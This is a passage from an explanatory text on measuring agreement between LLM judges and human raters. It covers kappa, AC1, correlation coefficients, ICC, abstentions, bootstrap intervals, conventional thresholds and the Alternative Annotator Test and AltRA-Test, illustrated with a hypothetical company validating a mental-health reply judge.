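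A judge with fixed error rates shows what each side has right. Suppose it gets 13% of good replies wrong and 13% of bad ones, and the only thing that changes is how many replies are good:

| Replies that raters mark MET | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Judge's UNMET marks that raters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 87% |
| 85% | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 54% |
| 95% | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 26% |

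The judge is equally skilled in every row, so Gwet has a point when he objects that kappa drops by half. But the last column drops too. When bad replies are rare, most of the replies this judge rejects are good. Anyone relying on its rejections ought to know that, yet AC1 rises as the rejections become less trustworthy.

Skewed labels do not explain the low kappa of the company's own judge. If its validation set were half good and half bad replies, and its error rate on each kind stayed the same, agreement would fall from 0.87 to 0.70 and AC1 from 0.83 to 0.44, but kappa would barely move, from 0.44 to 0.41. The low kappa reflects a real fault in the judge, which accepts more than half of the bad replies. Kappa alone is not enough to distinguish this judge from one with a 13% error rate and a very skewed validation set, so the company should also report how often the judge errs on each kind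 of reply.

Researchers who validate judges have not settled which statistic to use when labels are unbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports percent agreement, AC1 and PABAK, an adjusted kappa that equals 2p_o − 1 for two categories (0.74 for the company's judge). *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 because its labels are also unbalanced. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that percent agreement can greatly overstate how consistent judges are when one label dominates.

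### Five names for one number

Some papers add correlation coefficients to the list. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, and Kendall's tau compares the order in which two scorers put each pair of items. The phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) are for data with two categories. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that on MET/UNMET marks all five are the same number:

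φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 2,080/4,641 = 0.45

When every score is 0 or 1, Pearson's correlation is the same as phi, also called MCC. Spearman's has the same value, because it is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. All the UNMET replies tie for one rank and all the MET replies tie for another, so ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which doesn't change the correlation.

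Kendall's tau compares pairs of replies. A pair counts as agreement if both scorers prefer the same reply, which happens when one reply is among the 160 that both accepted and the other is among the 14 that both rejected. There are 160 × 14, or 2,240, such pairs. The scorers prefer opposite replies in 10 × 16, or 160, pairs. The difference is the 2,080 in the formula's numerator, and the usual correction for ties gives the denominator. Since all five coefficients reduce to the same calculation here, a paper that lists each of them as 0.45 has only one piece of evidence for its judge.

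Rao and Callison-Burch also audited 24 papers on language-model judges and evaluators. Their audit records no paper that reported several of these coefficients on raw binary marks. The papers with several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the coefficients differ. The audit is stronger evidence of another problem. Papers treated ties, invalid outputs and refusals in different ways, and almost never presented the treatment as a deliberate choice.

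Kappa does add something to phi. The two have the same numerator, apart from a factor of two, but different denominators:

κ = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

Kappa equals phi when the judge and the raters mark the same share of items MET, and otherwise it is closer to zero. The company's judge marks 88% of items MET and its raters mark 85%, so the two coefficients are almost equal, with kappa at 0.444 and phi at 0.448. If raters mark 100 of 200 replies MET and a very strict judge marks only 20, all of them among the raters' 100, kappa is 0.20 and phi is 0.33. A wide gap between kappa and phi shows that the judge is much stricter or more lenient than the raters overall.

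The gap can be narrow even when the judge makes many errors, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected replies offset each other in the totals. The size of the gap also doesn't show whether the judge accepted too many replies or too few. If the company's judge had wrongly accepted 10 replies and wrongly rejected 16, instead of 16 and 10, kappa, phi, AC1, percent agreement and F1 for MET would all be the same. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall.

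### Scores on a scale and choices between pairs

If the raters and judge scored replies from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa would treat a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. *Weighted kappa* counts larger differences more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

O_ij is the share of items that one scorer gives i and the other gives j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that difference. Quadratic weights, (i − j)², are common. They give a one-point difference a penalty of 1 and a four-point difference a penalty of 16. Alpha can use similar penalties.

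The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits continuous scores, and researchers often use it for ratings with several ordered levels too. It extends the reliability formula by counting differences in strictness between scorers as a source of error:

ICC = Var(items) / (Var(items) + Var(scorers) + Var(error))

From a table of n items and k scorers, a researcher can estimate it as

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

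MS_I, MS_R and MS_E are mean squares, which measure the variation between items, the variation between scorers and the remaining variation. Suppose raters score five replies 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and the judge scores them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Pearson's correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.56 because the judge scores every reply two points higher. With a pass mark of 5, the raters would pass two of these replies and the judge would pass four. Some versions of the ICC ignore constant differences, so a report should state that its ICC is the version for *absolute agreement*.

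*Rank correlation* is appropriate when only the order matters. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, show how far order and agreement can diverge. They compared six judges with human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how relevant legal passages were to a search. Three of the judges scored as follows:

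| Judge | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC2 (quadratic) | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

LLaMA2-70B came second of the six judges on rank correlation and last on percent agreement. A judge like that could help sort search results, but a 3 from it isn't equivalent to a 3 from a human.

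Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead on skewed ratings, because its denominator shrinks when most ratings fall into one category. They prefer AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered scores. But their explanation mistakenly attributes alpha's denominator to AC2, and Vach and Gerke note that AC2, too, can be high when two scorers' ratings are unrelated. In Pradhan and colleagues' results, alpha and AC2 rank the six judges in almost the same order, with GPT-4o first on both. The choice matters more when there is a fixed pass mark, since at 0.65 Mistral would pass on AC2 and fail on alpha.

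The grading scale can also affect agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks. Each student and model scored every item three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and could use fractions. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

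The evidence favors 0–5 only weakly, because its lead over 0–100 is small and the best scale varied by benchmark. On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions from Zheng and colleagues, 0–10 did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5, although each benchmark supplied only 25 items. The pooled figures are also much higher than the MT-Bench ones, partly because the pool mixes easy-to-score tasks with difficult ones. The study does give a good reason to validate a judge on the scale it will later use. When the same models scored MT-Bench answers on all three scales, each model's scores agreed across scales at only about 0.74 on average, even after conversion to a common range.

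When scorers choose the better of two replies, percent agreement is easier to interpret because each reply should win about half the time if the order is random. Ties still affect agreement after correcting for chance. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's corrected agreement with people is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

| Type of score | Suitable statistics | What else to report |
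|---|---|---|
| MET or UNMET | Percent agreement with kappa or alpha | The confusion matrix |
| Ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | The weights |
| Continuous, such as 0 to 100 | ICC for absolute agreement | The average difference between judge and raters |
| Order only | Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient | A warning that scores may not match |
| Choice between two replies | Percent agreement or kappa | The treatment of ties |

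### When a judge may decline to answer

Many prompts let a judge answer CANNOT_ASSESS if a reply doesn't contain enough information. Researchers then have to decide what to do with those answers. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example of 100 items in which the raters and the judge each abstain on 20, and both abstain on 10 of the same items:

| Treatment of abstentions | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa | F1 for MET |
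|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Count them as UNMET | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Keep them as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | – |

Each row measures something different. Leaving abstentions out measures how well the judge does on items that both it and the raters decided. Counting abstentions as UNMET measures whether the judge would pass the same items as the raters if unclear items fail, but it doesn't distinguish a confident rejection from an abstention. Keeping three categories also tests whether the judge abstains on the same items as the raters, but requires deciding whether confusing MET with CANNOT_ASSESS is as bad as confusing MET with UNMET. With three categories, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients also no longer coincide.

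Leaving abstentions out can greatly inflate agreement. If the company's judge had abstained on 20 of the 26 replies it got wrong, its agreement on the rest would be 174 out of 180, or 97%, even though it scored no more replies correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting *coverage*, the share of items the judge was willing to score, next to any such figure. Here coverage would be 90%. The company would also need a plan for the unscored replies, such as sending them to a clinician.

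### Pooling several criteria

Most rubrics have more than one criterion, so the company can reach a single figure in three ways. It can pool all the marks and compute one coefficient, compute a coefficient for each criterion and average them, or turn each reply's marks into an overall pass or fail and compute agreement on that.

Pooling marks across criteria can produce a high kappa even when the judge does no better than chance on each criterion. Suppose there are 400 replies and two criteria. The raters and the judge each mark 95% of the replies MET on "does not blame the user" and 5% MET on "asks directly about suicidal thoughts". Within each criterion, the judge's marks are unrelated to the raters', so kappa is 0 on both. But in the pool of 800 marks, the two agree on 724, and each marks MET exactly half the time, so kappa is 0.81. The pooled kappa is high because replies usually meet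 one criterion and usually fail the other, which the company could have learned without a judge.

Averaging the criteria would give 0 in this example, but an average can hide a weak criterion among strong ones. In the psychosis study, the three judges' overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, while kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reporting all three kinds of summary when a rubric has more than a handful of criteria. If every reply gets the same mark on some criterion, phi can't be computed because it requires dividing by zero. They advise listing that criterion with its counts and "NA" instead of dropping it or entering a 0.

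### Intervals that resample whole items

A coefficient from 200 replies is an estimate, and a different 200 would have given a different one. The *bootstrap* estimates how much the coefficient might vary. A program draws 200 replies at random from the validation set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes kappa for that sample, then repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

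For the company's judge, the interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.62 for kappa and from about 0.82 to 0.92 for percent agreement. Kappa is less certain because it depends heavily on the 30 replies that the raters rejected. Adding more replies like those would narrow its interval faster than adding more good ones, but the company would then have to correct for the changed mix when estimating agreement in actual use.

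With several criteria, the program should draw whole replies, keeping each reply's marks together. Those marks are not independent, because a judge that misreads a reply may get several criteria wrong at once. Suppose the judge marks five criteria on each of 200 replies, and its errors on the same reply correlate at 0.5. The 1,000 marks then carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 333, independent ones. If agreement is 87%, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, but drawing marks individually would give 2.1.

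The same problem arises when several replies answer the same prompt, because a judge that misinterprets the prompt may misjudge all of them. Drawing whole prompts, along with all their replies and marks, accounts for this. An evaluation with 1,000 marks but only 20 prompts may then have a very wide interval.

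## How much agreement to require before a machine scores alone

The company has to decide whether its judge's kappa of 0.44 is high enough for the judge to mark 1,000 replies alone. It can compare the figure with a fixed level, such as 0.80, or test whether the judge agrees with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would. Fixed levels are older and simpler, and many papers still use them.

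### Where the usual levels come from

The best-known verbal labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The article is mostly about general methods for analysing ratings. Its running example concerns two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who read the same patients' records and judged how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. To describe the results in consistent words, Landis and Koch gave each range of kappa a name:

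| Label | Lowest kappa that earns it |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| Substantial | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.21 |
| Slight | 0 |
| Poor | Any negative value |

They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. The neurologists agreed on which of four diagnostic classes to assign to 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30, so both count as "fair". Patients might not call this agreement fair, since the neurologists disagreed on more than half the cases in each group.

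The levels of 0.80 and 0.667 come from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news reports. Researchers in that field often looked for correlations between two coded variables. Krippendorff remarked that these correlations tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. He added that the coders' errors had to be random, and advised analysts to look for patterns in them. The usual rule is to rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and distrust anything lower.

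The rule spread to language technology research after Jean Carletta argued, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), that the field should adopt the methods of content analysis. In 2008, Carletta co-wrote an argument against treating agreement of 0.80 as a guarantee of quality.

Essay scoring has its own criteria, which researchers usually attribute to Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). As commonly cited, they have three parts:

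- The weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two human raters.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The usual explanation for 0.70 is that a correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variance in the scores. The other two parts address problems that a minimum does not. If two human raters agree at 0.90, a machine at 0.75 passes the minimum but agrees with a human rater much less than a second person would. The limit on the difference in averages rules out a machine that ranks essays well but scores them all too generously. If human scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the machine's average has to be between 3.38 and 3.62.

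### Fixed levels in current use

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applies Krippendorff's levels to the work of aid organisations. The team prepared 150 synthetic interviews in which refugees describe what their camp lacks. Two experienced coders chose the main need in each interview from nine codes, such as food or physical safety. The coders disagreed on 5.3% of the interviews (alpha 0.938), and a lead researcher settled those cases. The team then had 46 versions of 20 language models code every interview seven times, and took each version's most frequent answer.

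Of the 46 versions, 32 reached an alpha of 0.80 and counted as "reliable", six counted as "tentative" and eight as "unreliable". The stated cut-off between tentative and unreliable was 0.67, but the paper lists one version with an alpha of 0.651 as tentative and another with 0.664 as unreliable. Moving the first to the unreliable group would change the counts but matter little, because with 150 interviews the margin of error near 0.67 is about 0.08. That is too large to distinguish either version from one at 0.672, which counted as tentative.

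Versions with the same alpha also made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini both had an alpha of 0.899. When GPT-5.4 missed the main need, it nearly always chose another need that the refugee had presented as important. Only 0.3% of its codes were worse than that, compared with 5.3% for o4-mini, whose errors included passing mentions, irrelevant themes and unusable answers. An aid organisation would much prefer GPT-5.4's kind of error. Marston and colleagues conclude that overall reliability figures are not enough to decide whether to deploy a model.

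Verbal labels are also still in use. Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, tested 21 language models on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Their judge, a Brazilian model called Sabiá-4, decided whether each answer met a list of criteria. To check it, two people marked five models' answers to 11 questions, which gave 200 marks to compare. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the judge agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64. Santos and colleagues describe this as "substantial" agreement, citing Landis and Koch. Other common rules would have led to different conclusions:

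| Rule | Lowest acceptable value | Judge against first rater (0.69) | Judge against second rater (0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial" (Landis and Koch) | 0.61 | Passes | Passes |
| Tentative conclusions (Krippendorff) | 0.667 | Passes | Fails |
| Essay-scoring minimum | 0.70 | Fails | Fails |
| Essay scoring, at most 0.10 below human agreement | 0.72 | Fails | Fails |
| Reliable (Krippendorff) | 0.80 | Fails | Fails |

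The judge disagreed with the two raters on 10.5% and 13% of the marks, about twice as often as the raters disagreed with each other. Most of its errors were lenient. Santos and colleagues prefer lenient errors to strict ones in a benchmark for ranking models. In the invented company's evaluation, lenient errors would be worse, because they can mean accepting a dangerous reply.

### Should every evaluation use the same minimum?

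One objection to a universal minimum is that the right value depends on the purpose. A University of York statistics page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, gives this as the reason it is hard to say how large kappa should be. The company might accept a judge with a kappa of 0.50 for choosing between two drafts of a chat assistant, since errors on single replies largely average out. It should require a much higher kappa from a judge that decides which replies a clinician never sees.

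Kappa also depends on the share of good replies in the validation set. The judge with a 13% error rate in the previous section had a kappa of 0.74 when half the replies were good and 0.35 when 95% were. With the same error rate, it would pass a requirement of 0.60 on the first set and fail it on the second. A company that wanted to pass could add bad replies to a mostly good validation set.

Reidsma and Carletta object instead that a coefficient doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. To simulate training a program on human-assigned labels, they generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, then changed some of the labels to imitate human error, making 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the altered examples and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the altered labels and once against the correct ones.

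When the simulated human's errors were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because it had no pattern of errors to learn and often gave the correct label where the simulated human had not. When the simulated human overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and appeared more accurate than it was if kappa was low enough. This began below a kappa of about 0.55 when the examples' features predicted the correct labels very strongly, but could happen even above 0.80 when they predicted them weakly.

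Two judges that agree with clinicians equally often can give a model different results. Suppose clinicians would mark 700 of 1,000 replies MET, and each judge agrees with them on 900. The first judge wrongly accepts 50 replies and wrongly rejects 50, so it marks 700 MET. The second wrongly accepts 90 and wrongly rejects 10, so it marks 780 MET. Their kappas are 0.76 and 0.74, and both meet a requirement of 0.70. With a pass mark of 75%, the model fails under the first judge and passes under the second.

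A universal minimum still has practical advantages. Anyone can check it in seconds, and a team that has to meet 0.80 like everyone else can't lower the requirement after seeing its result. According to a handbook chapter on reliability from AgreeStat, researchers with long experience of kappa have found Landis and Koch's scale useful. A minimum also helps when the people a judge is compared with agree poorly. If two clinicians agree at only 0.30, a judge at 0.30 has matched them, but nobody should rely on its marks.

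These are good reasons to set a minimum before the results arrive, but they don't show that it should be 0.80, or the same for bar exams, refugee interviews and suicide risk. Researchers already vary it. Bentley and colleagues, for example, required 0.70 for their suicide-risk judge.

### Comparing the judge with another rater

Many researchers informally apply Page's standard, that a machine should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared machine judges with the majority labels of five experts on three tasks, using 135 items for each. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, and the researchers accepted the judges because each kappa fell within the range found between pairs of experts.

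That comparison favours the judge in two ways. The majority view of five experts is steadier than a single expert's, so it is easier to agree with. Five experts also form ten pairs, and the judge falls within the range even if it does only as well as the pair that agreed least.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, combined a fixed level with a more exact comparison. They had 54 language models score 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges reached it. The researchers then compared each judge's average kappa with the human raters using

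z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

They called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and also accepted judges with a higher z. 27 judges passed, but stricter or looser cut-offs for z would have passed anywhere from 18 to 33. The standard deviation is also unreliable, because it comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of people. The standard deviation was about 0.02, so a judge could fail by agreeing with people 0.03 less than they agreed with each other. If agreement had happened to vary more between the pairs, the test would have been much easier to pass.

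With a small validation set, a judge that is worse than a clinician may also look about as good by chance. Finding no significant difference between them is weak evidence that they are equally good, since small samples rarely show significant differences. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug can replace an established one, so they set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they would accept, and approve the new drug only if the data rule out a larger loss. For a judge, the margin is the largest loss of agreement the company would accept to avoid paying clinicians. A small sample then makes the judge harder to approve rather than easier, because it can rarely rule out a larger loss.

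### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a test on this principle. It needs at least three raters. Suppose clinicians A, B and C and the judge all mark the same 100 replies.

The test first leaves out clinician A. For each reply, it compares the judge's mark and A's mark with the marks of B and C. Whichever matches more of them is closer, and if they match the same number, the reply is a tie. The judge's *advantage probability* is the share of replies on which it is at least as close as A, and A's is the share on which A is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both, so the two probabilities usually add up to more than 1.

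Since the judge is much cheaper than a clinician, the test gives it a *cost allowance*, written ε. The judge "wins" against A if its advantage probability is significantly higher than A's minus ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

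where d is A's advantage probability minus the judge's, n is the number of replies and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single replies. Each difference is 1 if A was closer, −1 if the judge was closer and 0 for a tie. The more negative t is, the stronger the evidence for the judge.

The test then repeats all this for B and C. The table gives an invented set of results with ε at 0.2:

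| Clinician left out | Judge closer | Clinician closer | Ties | Judge's advantage probability | Clinician's advantage probability | p-value | Limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 74 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| C | 2 | 16 | 82 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

With three clinicians and MET/UNMET marks, a clinician is closer than the judge to the other two only when all three clinicians agree and the judge differs, so the number of such cases is the same in every row. The judge is closer only when the clinician disagrees with both of the others. C rarely does, so C is the hardest for the judge to beat.

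Three tests give the judge three chances of winning by luck, and the results are related because each clinician's marks also help to assess the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all declared wins, here to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th of m a limit of

k × 0.05 / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

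The judge wins against the last clinician in this order whose p-value is within its limit, and against every clinician before that one. Here it wins only against A. Without the correction, B's p-value of 0.034 would also have counted as a win.

The last step is to calculate the *winning rate*, the share of clinicians the judge wins against. A judge passes if its rate is at least 0.5. This judge wins against only one of the three clinicians, so it fails, although it would have passed without the correction.

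The judge would also have passed if the company had doubled the set to 200 replies and every count had doubled, because it would then have won against all three clinicians. A judge may therefore fail only because there were too few replies to be sure. The result depends just as much on the allowance. With 100 replies, this judge wins against all three clinicians at an allowance of 0.3 and against none at 0.15.

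Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark where GPT-4's agreement with people had done much to get machine judges accepted. Results also varied within a dataset. In a set of skin-lesion images, every model passed for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. A company whose rubric has several criteria should therefore test each one separately.

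The standard version of the test doesn't correct for agreement by chance, which can make it far too easy when most marks are the same. Suppose the three clinicians all mark the same 10 of the 100 replies UNMET, each of them is alone in marking another three UNMET, and the rest are MET. A judge that marks every reply MET loses to each clinician on 10 replies and wins on three. The gap of 0.07 is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the test counts this useless judge as beating all three clinicians. Calderon and colleagues found a real case in a dataset where people gave 89% of summaries a 5 out of 5 for consistency. The only model to pass on consistency was the one that also gave mostly 5s. They propose a version of the test that gives rare marks more weight, which the company would need.

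### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with individual raters, so each rater has to mark at least 30 items, and preferably 50 to 100. Many evaluations instead use a pool of raters who each mark only a few items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such pools. It requires at least three human marks on each item, which can come from any of the raters.

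The test asks what happens to agreement when a judge takes one seat on a panel of raters. It works by resampling:

1. A program draws a bootstrap sample of items from the validation set.
2. For each item drawn, it picks three of the human marks at random. Together these form the human panel, and the program computes its alpha.
3. It replaces one of the three marks on each item, chosen at random, with the judge's mark. This gives the mixed panel, and the program computes its alpha too.
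4. It subtracts the human alpha from the mixed alpha and adds a margin.
5. It repeats these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin adapts to how much the people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here k is the number of marks per panel and k_c is the panel size for which the researchers calibrated c. Both are 3 in the paper's experiments, so the fraction equals 1. With the default c of 0.1, the judge may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56.

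| Human alpha | Margin | Mixed panel may fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The fraction shrinks the margin for larger panels, where one judge matters less. With six marks per item, it halves the margin, which becomes 0.02 at a human alpha of 0.60.

An average of exactly 0.56 would not be enough to pass, because the 5th percentile must also be above 0.56. If the 5th percentile is 0.03 below the average, the mixed panel has to average more than 0.59. Using more items brings the 5th percentile closer to the average.

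A loss of 0.04 for the panel means a larger loss for the judge. After the judge replaces one person on a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the judge. If the remaining human pair stays at 0.60, a mixed alpha of 0.56 means that the judge agrees with people at about 0.54. That is a drop of 0.06, so this limit is stricter than the essay-scoring criteria, which allow a drop of 0.10. The BLUEX v2 validation had only two raters, too few for AltRA-Test. If a third had also agreed with them at 0.82, replacing one of the three with the judge would have lowered the panel's agreement to about 0.72, below the minimum of 0.80.

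Because alpha corrects for chance, AltRA-Test also rejects the judge that marks everything MET. In the example above, the three clinicians have an alpha of 0.74. Replacing one of them with that judge lowers alpha to 0.33, below the minimum of 0.71 that the margin allows.

Omar and colleagues first tried AltRA-Test on simulated data, where they knew whether each judge made fewer errors than the raters. With 200 items and a c of 0.1, 98% of the better judges passed and fewer than 5% of the worse ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the better judges passed. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

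They then tested 18 language models as judges on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, giving 201 pairs of judge and dataset. With a prompt that told them to reason before answering, the judges passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. When the researchers counted each judge's best result from up to five kinds of prompt, the number rose to 95, or 47%. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because each extra prompt gave a judge another chance to pass by luck.

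Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four of the other datasets. On one of those four, about loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, and even the best judge lowered it to 0.61. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110 to pass. This is encouraging for a company with a small budget, but it gives little information about judges that are only just good enough.

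One dataset, a collection of small photographs, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the right judges passed. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did.

Most datasets have no such labels, so a pass shows only that the judge agrees with the human raters about as well as they agree with each other. This is easy to achieve when the raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

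A model can also pass for the whole pool of raters but fit some of them poorly. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when the panels came from all raters. In separate tests for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

The test also cannot detect errors that the judge and the raters share. Suppose a user says they have been giving away their belongings, and the assistant congratulates them on decluttering. If the clinicians and the judge all miss the warning sign and mark the reply MET, the mixed panel agrees perfectly, and the shared mistake helps the judge pass.

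### The conventions inside the tests

Both tests replace "is 0.80 enough?" with a better question, but the answer still depends on numbers that somebody had to choose.

| Choice | Recommended value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost allowance (Alternative Annotator Test) | 0.2, 0.15 or 0.1 | A rule of thumb based on the type of rater |
| Winning rate (Alternative Annotator Test) | 0.5 | A majority of raters |
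| c (AltRA-Test) | 0.1 | Simulations |
| Lowest human alpha (AltRA-Test) | 0.2 | The label "fair", supported by simulations |
| Significance level (both) | 0.05 | Statistical custom |

Calderon and colleagues recommended cost allowances between 0.05 and 0.3 because nearly all their models failed below that range and nearly all passed above it. Values within the range let the test distinguish between judges, but passing at 0.2 doesn't show that a judge is good enough for any particular job. They say the winning rate can also be adjusted, and suggest a stricter one where the stakes are high.

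The value of c has a firmer basis, because the simulations show how often better and worse judges pass at each setting. But Omar and colleagues chose it to keep wrong acceptances under 5%, a conventional limit. The simulations also can't show whether 10% more disagreement is tolerable. It may be harmless in restaurant reviews but unacceptable in replies to people at risk of suicide. The 2026 test's minimum human alpha of 0.2 comes from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, where it is the arbitrary lower bound of "fair" agreement.

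The cost allowance needs the most thought in the company's case. Its raters are clinicians, whose time is expensive, so the rule of thumb sets the allowance at 0.2, the most lenient value. But evaluations use clinicians because mistakes can hurt people, which is a reason to be strict. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider. The company could reasonably choose 0.05 and give the risk of harm as its reason. It would then have to collect far more than 100 replies and be prepared to keep paying clinicians if no judge passed.

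## Checking for errors that high agreement hides

Suppose the company finds a judge that meets its required agreement. The coefficient shows how closely the judge matched the clinicians on 200 replies, with one prompt and one version of the judge model. Further checks can reveal errors that the coefficient doesn't show:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the judge again on the same items | Verdicts that change at random |
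| Swap the order of the answers | A preference for an answer because of its position |
| Reword the instructions and reformat the replies | Verdicts that depend on wording or layout |
| Compute agreement for each criterion and topic | A weak criterion hidden among strong ones |
| Compare the judge with raters for each model family | Leniency that favours some models |
| Validate again when the judge model changes | Changes in score that come from the judge |
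| Collect new human marks after training a model on the judge's scores | Tricks that the model has learned |

The first three need no further human ratings, so there is little reason to skip them.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran several of these checks on 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments across three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

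On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, a gap of 33.8 to 41.3 points depending on the judge. Kappa's correction for chance, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of this gap. If each answer wins half the time, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, since the percentages leave out items that people called a tie and the kappas appear to include them.

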